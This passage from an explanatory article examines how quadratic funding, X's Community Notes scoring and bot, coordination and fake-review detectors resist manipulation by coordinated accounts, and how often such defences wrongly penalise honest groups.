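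This is a good reply when donors care about one another's benefit, because the plain formula then overpays them, as it did the two friends. It is less convincing when people agree because they have the same needs or have seen the same evidence. If each donor gives only for their own benefit, the plain formula already gives the right amount, and a discount for similar tastes underfunds the project. Donation records look the same in both cases. Applying the discount doesn't require accusing anyone, but a close community still loses money, which goes to others because the pool is fixed.

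Some organisers have responded by weakening the discount. Gitcoin's *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Round Retrospective* (2024) describes a round in which the discount "unintentionally penalized" projects that had recruited their own supporters. The organisers instead paid out the average of the CO-QF and plain QF results. They also objected to defending results from an algorithm they did not fully understand. Gitcoin now advises against using CO-QF in tight-knit groups.

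### False diversity

A campaign can defeat the discount by making its accounts look unconnected. This was easy when Gitcoin grouped people by the exact set of projects they supported. A hundred fake accounts could each give $1 to a sham project and a few cents to a different combination of other projects. Seven other projects offer 128 combinations, enough to put every account in its own group and restore the full match of $9,900. Miller and colleagues dropped that version because of this flaw.

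Weighted groups make the disguise more expensive. Suppose the hundred accounts each give $1 to the sham project and 25 cents to one of 20 other projects, with five accounts assigned to each. A fifth of each account's money goes to the other project, so each set of five counts for 5 × $1 × 0.2, or $1. With 380 ordered pairs of sets, the match is $380. It would be $950 if each account gave a full dollar to its other project, and zero if it gave nothing. These amounts are far below $9,900, but the discount also shrinks honest projects' matches, so the sham project's share of the pool may fall by much less.

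Honest donors have the same reason as attackers to spread their money across projects. The OpenCivics organisers drafted a message asking people who cared about only one project to make a small donation to another, so that their main donation would count. Giveth's *Galactic Giving Round Results (May 2-16, 2024)* (2024) says the algorithm is more likely to treat donors as "unique" if they support more projects. This advice helps newcomers avoid an unfair loss, but attackers can follow it too, and it makes a second donation weaker evidence of independence.

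In the GG23 discussion, a user alleged that some projects had done something similar by sending money to wallets that passed the identity checks. According to the user, these wallets returned more than 99% of the money as donations and gave tiny amounts to a few other projects. Gitcoin said it was investigating, and the thread does not confirm the allegation.

Groups based on employers or neighbourhoods would be harder to fake than groups based on donations. But *Why is Quadratic Funding so Hard?*, a personal essay, points out that people would try to manipulate how organisers drew the groups, much as politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Even with accurate records, an attacker could bribe real people from different groups so that their support looked diverse. Donors who state their own affiliations have a reason to hide the ones they share with other donors, and Miller and colleagues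 leave open how to make them answer truthfully.

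## How Community Notes combines its defences

Community Notes also favours support from different groups. It infers each contributor's viewpoint from their ratings of earlier notes, so it doesn't need records of anyone's employer or neighbourhood. It then runs several further checks for ratings that the viewpoint model alone would wrongly accept.

A note is usually one or two sentences with links to sources, and contributors rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. In the 2021 pilot, called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% Helpful ratings, as its designers recall in an interview (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*). X replaced vote counting with the current model in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The designers had decided to publish both the code and the ratings, and they thought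 this would make a plain vote count too easy to manipulate.

### The model behind a note's score

The model scores a Helpful rating as 1, a Somewhat Helpful one as 0.5 and a Not Helpful one as 0. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

μ + *i<sub>u</sub>* + *i<sub>n</sub>* + *f<sub>u</sub>* × *f<sub>n</sub>*

The global term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater term *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous the rater is compared with others. The numbers *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term *i<sub>n</sub>* is the support that the other terms don't explain. To appear on X, a note generally needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

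Nobody labels the two ends of the scale. The software chooses all the numbers together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large values. In practice the scale typically matches political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Stanford researchers and Community Notes engineers.

The penalty stops one-sided support from raising the note term. It is 0.15 per squared unit for the note term but 0.03 for viewpoints, so the model attributes support to viewpoints whenever it can. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that pull it towards zero.

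Suppose μ and every rater's own term are each fixed at 0.17, a typical value on X. Subtracting both leaves 0.66 for a Helpful rating (1 − 0.34) and −0.34 for a Not Helpful one (0 − 0.34). Scoring the note then amounts to fitting a straight line to these remainders, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note term. In the table, one side's raters are all at 0.8 and the other side's at −0.8.

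| Ratings | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Reaches 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Helpful from each side | 0.54 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 Helpful from one side | 0.15 | 0.60 | No |
| 400 Helpful from one side | 0.16 | 0.63 | No |
| 20 Helpful from one side, 20 Not Helpful from the other | 0.13 | 0.58 | No |
| 4 Helpful from each side | 0.31 | 0 | No |

When all the support comes from viewpoint 0.8, a flat line at 0.66 and a line that climbs from 0.16 to 0.66 fit the ratings about equally well. The climbing line has the smaller penalty, so fitting the model produces that line, and the note is treated as partisan. Adding ten times as many supporters hardly changes the result. When both sides approve, only a flat line fits, so the note term has to be high.

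The protection is weaker against supporters near the centre. If the 400 one-sided supporters were at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the note term would be 0.45. X therefore also requires a note to have at least four Helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero.

In the last row of the table, eight honest raters from both sides agree unanimously, but the penalty still keeps the note from passing. With raters split evenly, a note needs 14 unanimous ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in the main model, and found that about a third would have qualified with more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further eligible ratings after their first day. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

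### Which raters count

The penalty, called regularisation, also pulls a new rater's estimated viewpoint towards zero. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the model therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and support from neutral raters raises the note term most. X doesn't count anyone's ratings until they have made at least ten, which gives the model some data for estimating their viewpoint.

The main model then fits the ratings twice, dropping raters with a poor record before it scores the notes again. A rater stays in if at least two thirds of their ratings match the Helpful or Not Helpful statuses that the model gave those notes. People who write notes face a second test, described in Community Notes' *contributor scores*. X takes the share of a writer's notes that reached Helpful status and subtracts five times the share that reached Not Helpful status. If the result is below zero, the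 second round ignores that person's ratings. Someone with 20 rated notes, of which three were Helpful and one was Not Helpful, would score 0.15 − 0.25, or −0.10, and be excluded from the second round.

This filter favours raters who agree with a consensus that they helped to form, so an honest person with unusual but good judgement can fail it. X also runs separate models for certain topics without the filter because, according to the Community Notes (2025) guide, it would remove too many ratings from their smaller datasets. Ratings from someone the main model has excluded may therefore still count on some of the most contested subjects.

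X treats heavy activity as a risk too, whatever the rater's record. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters (roughly 1,500 of the about 1.5 million in the data), and a note that falls below a set level needs more ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) argues that a very active minority affects which notes keep their status. The recalculation protects against notes that this minority pushes up, but it doesn't help notes that the same people have voted down, because it matters only for notes that pass the ordinary test.

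### Ratings that move together

X also searches for coordinated raters, using patterns much like those in a co-action network. The name of one measure, post selection similarity, suggests that it looks for accounts that choose the same posts unusually often. In May 2025 X extended the detector to cover coordination between a note's writer and its raters. This matters because members of a group can write a note and rate it up without endorsing one another in any other way.

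Press accounts differ on what happens to the suspect ratings. Social Media Today reported that the system would treat them as coming from one user. X announced that the scorer prevents such ratings "from contributing to notes achieving helpful status", which sounds like removal (quoted in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system*, 2025). Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on the system, write that the scorer can either drop the ratings or recalculate the scores without them and look for notes that change a lot.

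X's descriptions therefore support the view that a group's ratings are removed, either from the score itself or in a test run. They don't rule out that one rating from each group is kept, which may be what Social Media Today meant. Keeping one rating makes little difference when there is a single large group. Suppose 20 unconnected people, spread evenly across both sides, give a note 14 Helpful and six Not Helpful ratings, and 20 linked accounts with similarly varied viewpoints all rate it Helpful.

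| Treatment of the 20 linked ratings | Note term |
|---|---|
| Count them all | 0.42 |
| Count them as one | 0.26 |
| Remove them | 0.25 |

Either correction keeps the note well below 0.40. The choice would matter more if the detector found ten separate pairs instead of one group of 20, because counting each pair as one rating would leave a note term of about 0.35.

X doesn't appear to publish a false positive rate or recall for this detector, and Selvam and colleagues give neither. Outsiders can run the public code and count how many ratings it removes, but the count doesn't show how many of those ratings came from people who had coordinated.

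X has published the false-alarm rate it accepts for one other automated check, a model that predicts whether a note that has just reached Helpful status will soon lose it. One of the model's inputs, added in March 2025, is how bursty the ratings are. Every note waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, and one the model flags can wait up to 180 minutes. According to the Community Notes guide, X set the model to extend the wait for no more than 60% of the notes that go on to keep their Helpful status. A needless delay holds a good note back for at most three hours, but posts get much of their attention early.

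### Asking a random sample

Most raters choose which notes to rate, so a group can send all its members to the same one. X therefore compares a note's ordinary score with a second score based only on ratings it requested by notifying randomly chosen contributors. If raters who chose the note themselves like it much more than those X invited, the scorer holds the note back.

The check appears to apply once a note has at least eight ratings from randomly notified people, including two from each side. It seems to block the note if the score from those ratings is 0.3 or lower and more than 0.15 below the ordinary score. A note with an ordinary score of 0.42 would fail with a sample score of 0.25 but pass with 0.29, because the gap would then be only 0.13. Selvam and colleagues confirm that a gap above a set limit blocks a note, but they do not give the limit, and X can change it whenever it updates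 the scorer.

Selvam and colleagues developed the check after finding, in simulations on X's historical data, that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between the two sides. Random selection makes this much harder. If X invites 1% of contributors to rate a note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number invited. Knowing the rule helps the attacker little, since the draw is different for every note. X could have got the same protection by accepting ratings only from invited people, but then notes would have collected ratings more slowly.

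The check does not cover a note with seven sampled ratings. Invited people can also ignore the notification, so those who answer are not quite a random sample, and a group whose members always answer will be overrepresented.

Small samples can also hurt good notes. If X calculates the sample score with the same penalty as the ordinary one, eight unanimous Helpful ratings give only 0.31. One Not Helpful rating among the eight would lower that to about 0.25, enough to block a note with an ordinary score of 0.42. A sample of 30 with the same proportion of dissent would score about 0.41 and pass easily.

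### Every check can say no

A note must pass all of these tests, and others based on the reasons raters give. If many raters tick a complaint such as missing or unreliable sources, the required note term rises from 0.40 to 0.50. No added check can cause a note to be published if the underlying models have rejected it.

Requiring a note to pass several checks makes the system strong against one kind of manipulation, pushing a bad note onto a post, but it also means more good notes are rejected. If five independent checks each passed 95% of good notes, only 77% would pass all five. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Many of the others are poor or unnecessary, so this figure doesn't show how often good notes are rejected. Baxter and colleagues defend a high bar, arguing that a note people consider unfair could reduce trust in all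 the others.

Laprevotte proposes relaxing the bar for publication by using X's past decisions. For each side, the rule records how much support and opposition a note has, how many people have rated it and how many of those hold views far from the centre. It publishes a note if the evidence is at least as strong on every measure as it was for a set number of notes that X has already published, and if one additional strongly negative rating would not change the result. On 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule reproduced 75.4% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. Randomly sampled raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's system published. For notes that both systems published, the rule was typically 0.9 hours faster.

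That comparison is encouraging because the people who judged the results had not chosen the notes. But the rule was learned from ratings people gave under X's present system. If X adopted the rule, attackers would target its new requirements.

### Campaigns to suppress a note

Keeping a correction off a post is easier than getting one onto it, because every additional requirement makes a note harder to publish. Social Media Today reports that studies have found organised groups of contributors working to remove notes they dislike, but it does not give the size of these groups.

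In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked how many hostile raters it would take to manipulate the system. They ran X's public code on simulated ratings, so that they knew which notes were truly helpful and which raters were dishonest. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters as they are on X. The dishonest raters behaved normally, except that they rated helpful notes from the side they opposed as if the notes were unhelpful.

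The two sides' results began to diverge when about 5% of raters were dishonest. At about 20%, none of the targeted side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. The share of all the targeted side's notes that X would have published fell from about 20% to 1%. The attackers needed fewer people when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. The share of dishonest raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

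An even smaller share of raters, about 12%, could stop every helpful note from appearing if they attacked helpful notes from both sides. The reputation filter removed most of these attackers when their share was below that level, but above it they changed the consensus so much that their own ratings matched it, and the filter stopped working. Raters who target only one side also have many chances to build a good record. About 38% of the simulated notes were helpful enough to publish, and only half of these were on the targeted side, so such a rater rated roughly four notes in five honestly.

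The reputation filter is the only defence against dishonest raters that Truong and colleagues describe. Their simulation also assigned notes to raters at random, which left little for the coordination detector to find. Members of a real group would concentrate on the notes they cared about, so they would rate many of the same ones. The simulated data had no invited sample either, though X's sample check is designed to stop notes from being published and would not have restored a suppressed one. The simulation is therefore a fair test of the core model and its filter, but its 5% to 20% range is not an estimate for the whole system.

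The percentages are also harder to interpret than they look. X had about 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data, so 20% would be about 230,000 people. No known campaign on Community Notes is anywhere near that size. But the average note had only about 71 ratings, and 20% of those is 14. A small group that concentrated on a few notes could reach that share, but the coordination detector could then spot it much more easily. The simulations don't show which effect would be larger.

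Even without dishonest raters, the model failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes in the baseline simulation, so a suppressed note is poor evidence of an attack. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published. That could reveal a large campaign, but X would have to know which side each note belonged to, and the model's estimates of this become less accurate during an attack.

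Published notes can also disappear without a campaign. Many more people see and rate a note once it is published. Those who share the writer's views tend to support it, while others tend to rate it Not Helpful, so a note that began with broad agreement can end up looking partisan. X tries to limit this by letting some published notes keep their status until the note term falls below 0.39 instead of 0.40, a very small margin. A note's status becomes permanent two weeks after the note is written.

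### Giving better raters more influence

Once the main model has admitted a rater and adjusted for their viewpoint, their rating influences the note term as much as anyone else's. Goyal and colleagues propose to change this in Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization by multiplying the note term by a number for each rater, ρ. This number measures how closely the person's ratings follow the quality of notes after the model has removed the effects of generosity and viewpoint. If what remains of their ratings looks like noise, ρ is near zero.

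Without the penalty, the new note term is the sum of ρ × *d* over all raters, divided by the sum of ρ², where *d* is what remains of each rating. Suppose 20 good raters find a note Helpful, each with a *d* of 0.66, and ten attackers rate it Not Helpful, each with a *d* of −0.34. If every rater has a ρ of 1, the note term is (13.2 − 3.4)/30, or 0.33. If the attackers' ρ is 0.2 instead, it is (13.2 − 0.68)/20.4, or 0.61, close to the 0.66 that the good raters alone would produce.

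Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization accounts for viewpoint before estimating a rater's quality. A model that equated consistency with quality would instead give more influence to a partisan who approves of everything from one side, because that person's ratings are perfectly consistent.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. They split the ratings in half and found that raters who followed quality closely in one half also tended to do so in the other, so ρ measures something stable. On notes with many ratings, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's basic model. That would help with the delays as well as with manipulation.

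In the attack tests, the researchers added coordinated raters to the real data and had them target notes from the opposing side. The targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the basic model. In fully simulated data, where the researchers knew who the bad raters were, ranking raters by ρ placed a random good rater above a random bad one more than 94% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the defence works against attackers who rate carelessly or always in one direction, but weaker evidence that it works against patient ones. A patient attacker could build up a high ρ on ordinary notes and then use it to sway an important one, as they could with the influence limiter. The comparison was also only with the basic model, not with X's full set of checks, some of which might already have caught the added raters.

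### Public rules and secret ones

X publishes the scoring code and the ratings so that anyone can audit them. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the algorithm independently and matched 99.7% of the statuses that notes had on X. That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because about 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, so a program that gave every note that status would be right 88% of the time. The match is still strong evidence that the public code is essentially the code X uses. This is worth checking because X develops the scorer privately and exports a copy with each update.

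Openness has also led directly to repairs. Selvam and colleagues found the weakness in the core model by studying the public code and data, and X deployed countermeasures before they published. People outside the company have written some of the scoring code. Because X's staff can't promote or demote a single note, the public can check that X applies the same rules to everyone. But if a detector wrongly discounts an honest group, staff have to change the system to restore the group's note.

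Attackers can use the same files to estimate where each rater and note stands, and to test a plan on their own computers without risking an account. Selvam and colleagues estimate that building the necessary prediction model costs close to nothing, and concede that X can't raise that cost without becoming less transparent. X does publish the ratings 48 hours late, so an attacker has to predict the most recent scores. Its rules also forbid manipulation, though that matters only if X catches the people responsible.

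The commitment to public data also limits the evidence the scorer can use. Baxter and colleagues say they ruled out using likes and other engagement on X because the data behind the scorer had to be public. IP addresses and device records, which can often distinguish one person with ten accounts from ten people who agree, are private too. X can still suspend accounts for breaking its rules, but the scorer has to detect a campaign from ratings alone.

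Secrecy would make attacks harder to rehearse, but attackers could still rate notes and see which ones appeared. It would also leave outsiders unable to measure how often the system fails. Truong and colleagues had to study X because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithm. Meta's closed version publishes about 6% of proposed notes, and Laprevotte reports that the company considers it too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries. Keeping the algorithm closed was therefore not enough to make Meta confident in the system. The comparison with X can't show that secrecy made things worse, because Meta's programme is newer and smaller.

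Publishing is easiest to justify for defences that still work when attackers know how they work. The random sample is one such defence, because attackers who know the threshold still don't know whom X will invite. The coordination detector is more vulnerable, because a group that can run it themselves can keep adjusting their ratings until it no longer detects them.

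## How often honest groups are flagged

A detector can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because honest accounts usually far outnumber manipulators. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts manipulate a score, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 800 manipulators and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest accounts, so its precision is 800/5,750, or 14%.

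If 10% of the accounts were manipulators, the same detector would have a precision of 64%. If only 1% were, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.8% for half of the flagged accounts to be manipulators, and to 0.09% for nine in ten to be.

### Errors that fall on whole communities

A false positive rate is an average over accounts, so it does not show whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated in a few groups. Members of an honest community share habits, so whatever makes one look suspicious will often make the others look suspicious too.

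Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts, and a fan club has 1,000 honest members. If the detector's errors were independent, it would flag about 50 members, and almost always between 30 and 70. But a detector that looks for clusters may flag nearly everyone in a club or nearly no one. It would have the same 5% false positive rate if it flagged every member of one club in 20 and no one in the others. Losing a random 5% of honest votes hardly changes a score, but losing a whole club's votes could remove most of the votes for an obscure album.

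Clustered errors also make a detector harder to test. Suppose researchers test one on 10,000 honest accounts from 20 communities, and it flags nobody. If errors on different accounts were independent, the actual false positive rate would very probably be below 0.03%. But if the detector flags communities as a whole, the test has only 20 independent results, and the detector could still wrongly flag up to about 14% of honest communities.

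### What happened with bot detection

Some of the best evidence of uneven errors comes from Botometer, a tool that estimated whether software was running a Twitter account. It gave each account a score from 0 to 1, and social scientists often treated accounts above a chosen threshold as bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports how often Botometer misclassified accounts that certainly belonged to people or organisations.

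| Group | Wrongly classed as bots |
|---|---|
| NASA-related accounts, 2019 | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates, 2019 | 12% |
| Reuters journalists, 2019 | 17.7% |
| UN Women staff, 2019 | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa, 2019 | 35.9% |
| Members of the US Congress, 2018 | 47% |

By May 2019, Botometer's false-positive rate for members of Congress had dropped to 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that its developers may have added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That would have corrected the error for those few hundred accounts without necessarily reducing it for others.

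Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores over three months for 4,134 accounts known to be bots or humans. Botometer distinguished one set of bots from American politicians with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC was only 0.77 when the same bots were compared with German politicians, so the difference came entirely from the honest accounts.

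They also calculated precision and recall assuming that 15% of accounts were bots and that researchers used a threshold of 0.76, as a study of German parties' followers had done. Across all their data, precision was 59% and recall 20%. With German politicians as the humans, precision was 24% and recall 10%, which implies a false positive rate of only about 5.6%. If 1% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision below 2%.

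Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had misclassified at that threshold. Only one showed anything like automation, because she had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter. Most of the others had not been posting.

Gallwitz and Kreil inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic use. When they repeated the study of German parties' followers, the tool flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts. They examined 109 of these, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had posted only one tweet. They also examined 121 accounts from another team's list of 197,971 supposed bots that had tweeted about vaccines. They judged 116 to be human, including a trauma surgeon and a paediatrician, and the other five to be harmless automated accounts.

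These checks are strong evidence of poor precision, although Gallwitz and Kreil were already critics of the tool and knew it had flagged every account they judged. A sample of 109 also can't rule out bots entirely, since up to about 3% of the flagged followers, or several thousand accounts, could still have been automated.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser noted that a newer version of Botometer performed better overall, though they thought its training data for other languages was still inadequate. Hays and Schutzman (2023) later found a more general problem with the public datasets used to test bot detectors. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, they showed that simple rules using a few account features performed almost as well as the best detectors on most of these datasets. Detectors trained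 on them did not transfer well to new ones, because they had largely learned how each dataset's creators chose and labelled accounts rather than how bots differ from people. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) adds that each bot network has its own quirks, and that researchers know only the quirks of networks they have already found.

Honest groups with unusual habits are especially likely to be missing from the training data. *Don't blame it on the bots*, an article by the social network analysis company Graphika, gives the example of K-pop fans, who posted more than six billion tweets in 2019. That volume can look automated, but it came from real people. *FATe of Bots* (2026) points out that platforms sometimes remove accounts that a detector has wrongly flagged.

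### Coordination, deception and sincerity

For a public score, the main questions are usually whether the raters acted together, whether they hid who they were and whether their opinions were sincere. Whether software runs an account is seldom as important. Studies often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

| Example | Acted together | Hid who they were | Sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
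| Fans who each rate an album on the night it comes out | No | No | Yes |
| Customers who answer a public call to post bad reviews | Yes | No | Usually |
| A diner who praises a favourite restaurant from five accounts | One person acted alone | Yes | Yes |
| Real customers whom a seller pays for five stars | Yes | No, but they hid the payment | Often not |

Voting records mostly provide evidence about whether accounts acted together. To find out whether someone hid their identity, a platform usually needs private information such as device or payment records. Sincerity is even harder to establish, because a paid reviewer may really like the product. A detector may therefore do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a method that finds all five of the diner's accounts might also flag five friends who eat at the same restaurants.

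### Comparing campaigns with ordinary users

Even evidence that accounts acted together can disappear when researchers compare them with suitable ordinary users. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) reported that the covert Twitter campaigns of 13 states deliberately cooperated, based on how often their accounts interacted. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues tested this claim by comparing 26 campaigns from 16 countries with ordinary users who had posted about the same topics at the same time.

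For retweets and replies, each account's suspicion score for a foreign campaign was the product of two fractions. The first was the share of the account's retweets or replies that went to that campaign. The second was the number of those retweets or replies divided by the number of posts the campaign had written. If ten of an account's 100 retweets were of a campaign that had written 50 posts, the score would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. For an account with 1,000 retweets and a campaign with 5,000 posts, the same ten retweets would score only 0.00002. The formula thus adjusts for busy accounts and large campaigns coming into contact more often.

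Pantè and colleagues also measured how similar the accounts' retweets, hashtags, links and wording were, and how often they retweeted the same sources within ten seconds. They then tested whether connections between two states' campaigns were stronger than those between ordinary users in the corresponding control groups. None of the 197 tests found a significant difference. Only nine showed any difference in the direction of coordination, with *p*-values from 0.39 to 0.61. The Qatari campaign and the one from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked connected in the overall totals, but their *p*-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

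This removes the statistical evidence for cooperation but does not prove that the states never cooperated. The test compares whole groups, so it could miss a few dozen accounts working together among thousands. Some campaigns were also small, with 11 accounts in the Bangladeshi data and 29 in the Qatari data. Pantè and colleagues add that they found the ordinary users through hashtags, which may have made some control groups too broad or too narrow.

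The accounts in this study belonged to known campaigns, but honest groups face the same risk. People who follow the same news share many of the same posts, and without a control group an analyst can mistake this for coordination. In most of the tests that Silva and colleagues ran on the Iran 6 dataset, ordinary users looked more coordinated than the campaign.

### Coordinated groups during the Israel-Hamas war

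Groups that really act together may still be honest. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analysed 4.6 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, almost all from 7 October to 15 December 2023. They compared accounts by whom they retweeted and by the hashtags, links, words and images they posted. For each kind of behaviour, they kept only the most similar pairs, about one in 100,000, and combined these pairs into one network. They studied all 11 connected groups of at least six accounts, which contained 541 accounts in total.

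This procedure has no null model. Some pairs will always be the most similar, so it would return links even if nobody had coordinated. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) reports dense groups even where its methods failed to recover a known campaign. But the content of several of these 11 groups makes chance an unlikely explanation. In three, for example, the members had all posted the same text.

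Elmas and colleagues then examined each group's messages and the accounts it promoted. They considered four groups consistent with open organising:

- accounts that posted a ceasefire appeal by a Quaker lobbying organisation;
- accounts that shared peace messages from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community;
- accounts that shared religious greetings from a Pakistani Islamic organisation;
- accounts that asked for satellite internet access during a communications blackout in Gaza.

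Four other groups looked more inauthentic, because they mostly retweeted a few sources and wrote almost nothing of their own. They promoted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, an anonymous Indonesian news account, the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir and an Indian fact-checking organisation. The study did not place the remaining three groups in either category.

Elmas and colleagues conclude that most of the coordinated activity was advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian organising, and that treating coordination as harmful would misclassify most of the groups. "Most" refers to the number of groups, not accounts. The largest group, which promoted the Iranian accounts, contained at least 143 of the 541 accounts and was among the four more suspicious groups. Only four of the 11 groups clearly looked like open organising, so the conclusion also depends on how one classifies the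 other seven.

To look for harm more directly, the researchers had a language model check the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. The model classed 12 as misleading, and one researcher confirmed these against outside fact-checks. All 12 came from three of the four more suspicious groups. Another group spread one of the same claims by copying text, which this test did not cover. About two thirds of the 541 accounts had retweeted none of the 12 posts. The researchers describe manually checking only the posts the model flagged, so they may have missed other misleading posts.

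These results do not give a false positive rate, because nobody knows who controlled the accounts. The lobbying organisation had openly promoted the ceasefire appeal, but the accounts that copied it had written almost nothing else and retweeted heavily, which Elmas and colleagues say could indicate a network of bots. The accounts may therefore have been fake even though the organisation campaigned openly. Equally, someone who retweets a false claim may sincerely believe it and be using their own name.

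Hostile language did not reliably identify the groups that spread misleading claims. The group promoting Hizb ut-Tahrir used the most toxic language but posted none of the 12 misleading posts, while the group promoting the fact-checkers posted five and used less toxic language than ordinary users. The correlation between toxicity and misleading posts was 0.32 and not statistically significant, but 11 groups are too few to rule out a real connection.

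Targeting the most active accounts would also have worked badly. Elmas and colleagues simulated removing the 30 accounts that most often retweeted the 12 misleading posts, which eliminated 37% of those posts' retweets. Removing the 30 accounts that most often retweeted any of the 191 posts eliminated far fewer retweets of the misleading posts, because many of these accounts were promoting advocacy.

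### What Yelp's hidden reviews can prove

On review sites, the usual uncertainty is whether a review is sincere. Yelp reported that in 2025 its software did not recommend 17% of reviews, while staff removed another 11% and reviewers withdrew 2%. Researchers have often used the reviews that the software hides as examples of fakes, but it also hides some just for being unhelpful.

In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) examined about 64,000 reviews of hotels and restaurants in Chicago, of which Yelp had hidden about 14%. In tests with equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews, predictions based on the reviewers' behaviour identified which ones Yelp had hidden with 86% accuracy. Predictions based on the text alone were about 68% accurate, although similar methods were about 90% accurate on fake reviews that researchers had paid people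 to write.

Real fraudsters may write more convincingly than people paid a dollar for an experiment, or many of the hidden reviews may have been honest. Mukherjee and colleagues favour the first explanation and consider Yelp's filter reasonable. The 86% figure doesn't establish which explanation is right, because it shows that Yelp's decisions are closely related to behaviour without showing that people who behave unusually are lying.

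Suppose Yelp hides 140 of 1,000 reviews. If 130 of those are fake, it has hidden ten honest reviews. If 70 are fake, it has hidden 70 honest ones, which is at least 7.5% of all the honest reviews. A model that predicts Yelp's decisions could be equally accurate in both cases.

Hidden reviews are more informative about businesses in general than about any one business. *Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found that Yelp hid about 16% of restaurant reviews and that these tended to be more extreme than the others. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more suspicious reviews, and chains had fewer. This fits the businesses' incentives, since a weak reputation gives a restaurant more reason to cheat and chains benefit less from Yelp. Data on businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews supported the main results.

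Random mistakes by the filter would not create such patterns, but systematic ones could. If independent restaurants attract more first-time reviewers, and Yelp's filter is more likely to hide reviews from first-time reviewers, it would hide more of these restaurants' reviews even if nobody cheated. The sting makes this bias less likely to explain everything, because it identified dishonest businesses without relying on the filter. However, it does not show whether a particular hidden review is fake.

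Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that Yelp disproportionately hid reviews by less-established users, judged by their numbers of friends and reviews. This doesn't prove that Yelp was wrong to hide those reviews, because fraudsters also use new accounts. But an honest newcomer can't quickly build a long record, so any mistakes will fall mainly on people who rarely write reviews. A business that mostly serves such people would lose more of its honest reviews than one popular with regular Yelp users.

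### Should open mobilisation count?

A group can be honest about its identity and opinions and still make a score less accurate. Suppose a restaurant has 10,000 customers, of whom 7,000 are satisfied. A public call for bad reviews reaches 500 of the dissatisfied ones, and 200 of them post one. Only 1% of the other 9,500 customers post a review, giving 70 positive and 25 negative ones.

| Treatment of the 200 reviews | Positive share |
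|---|---|
| Count them all | 24% |
| Delete them | 74% |
| Weight the group as 5% of customers | 70% |

Every review is sincere, but counting them all gives a score 46 percentage points below the true share of satisfied customers. If a score should estimate the typical customer's experience, the platform has good reason to flag the 200 reviews, without alleging fraud, because these customers were far more likely than others to post. Deleting the reviews also introduces an error, but a much smaller one. Calculating the exact score requires knowing how many customers the call reached, which platforms rarely know.

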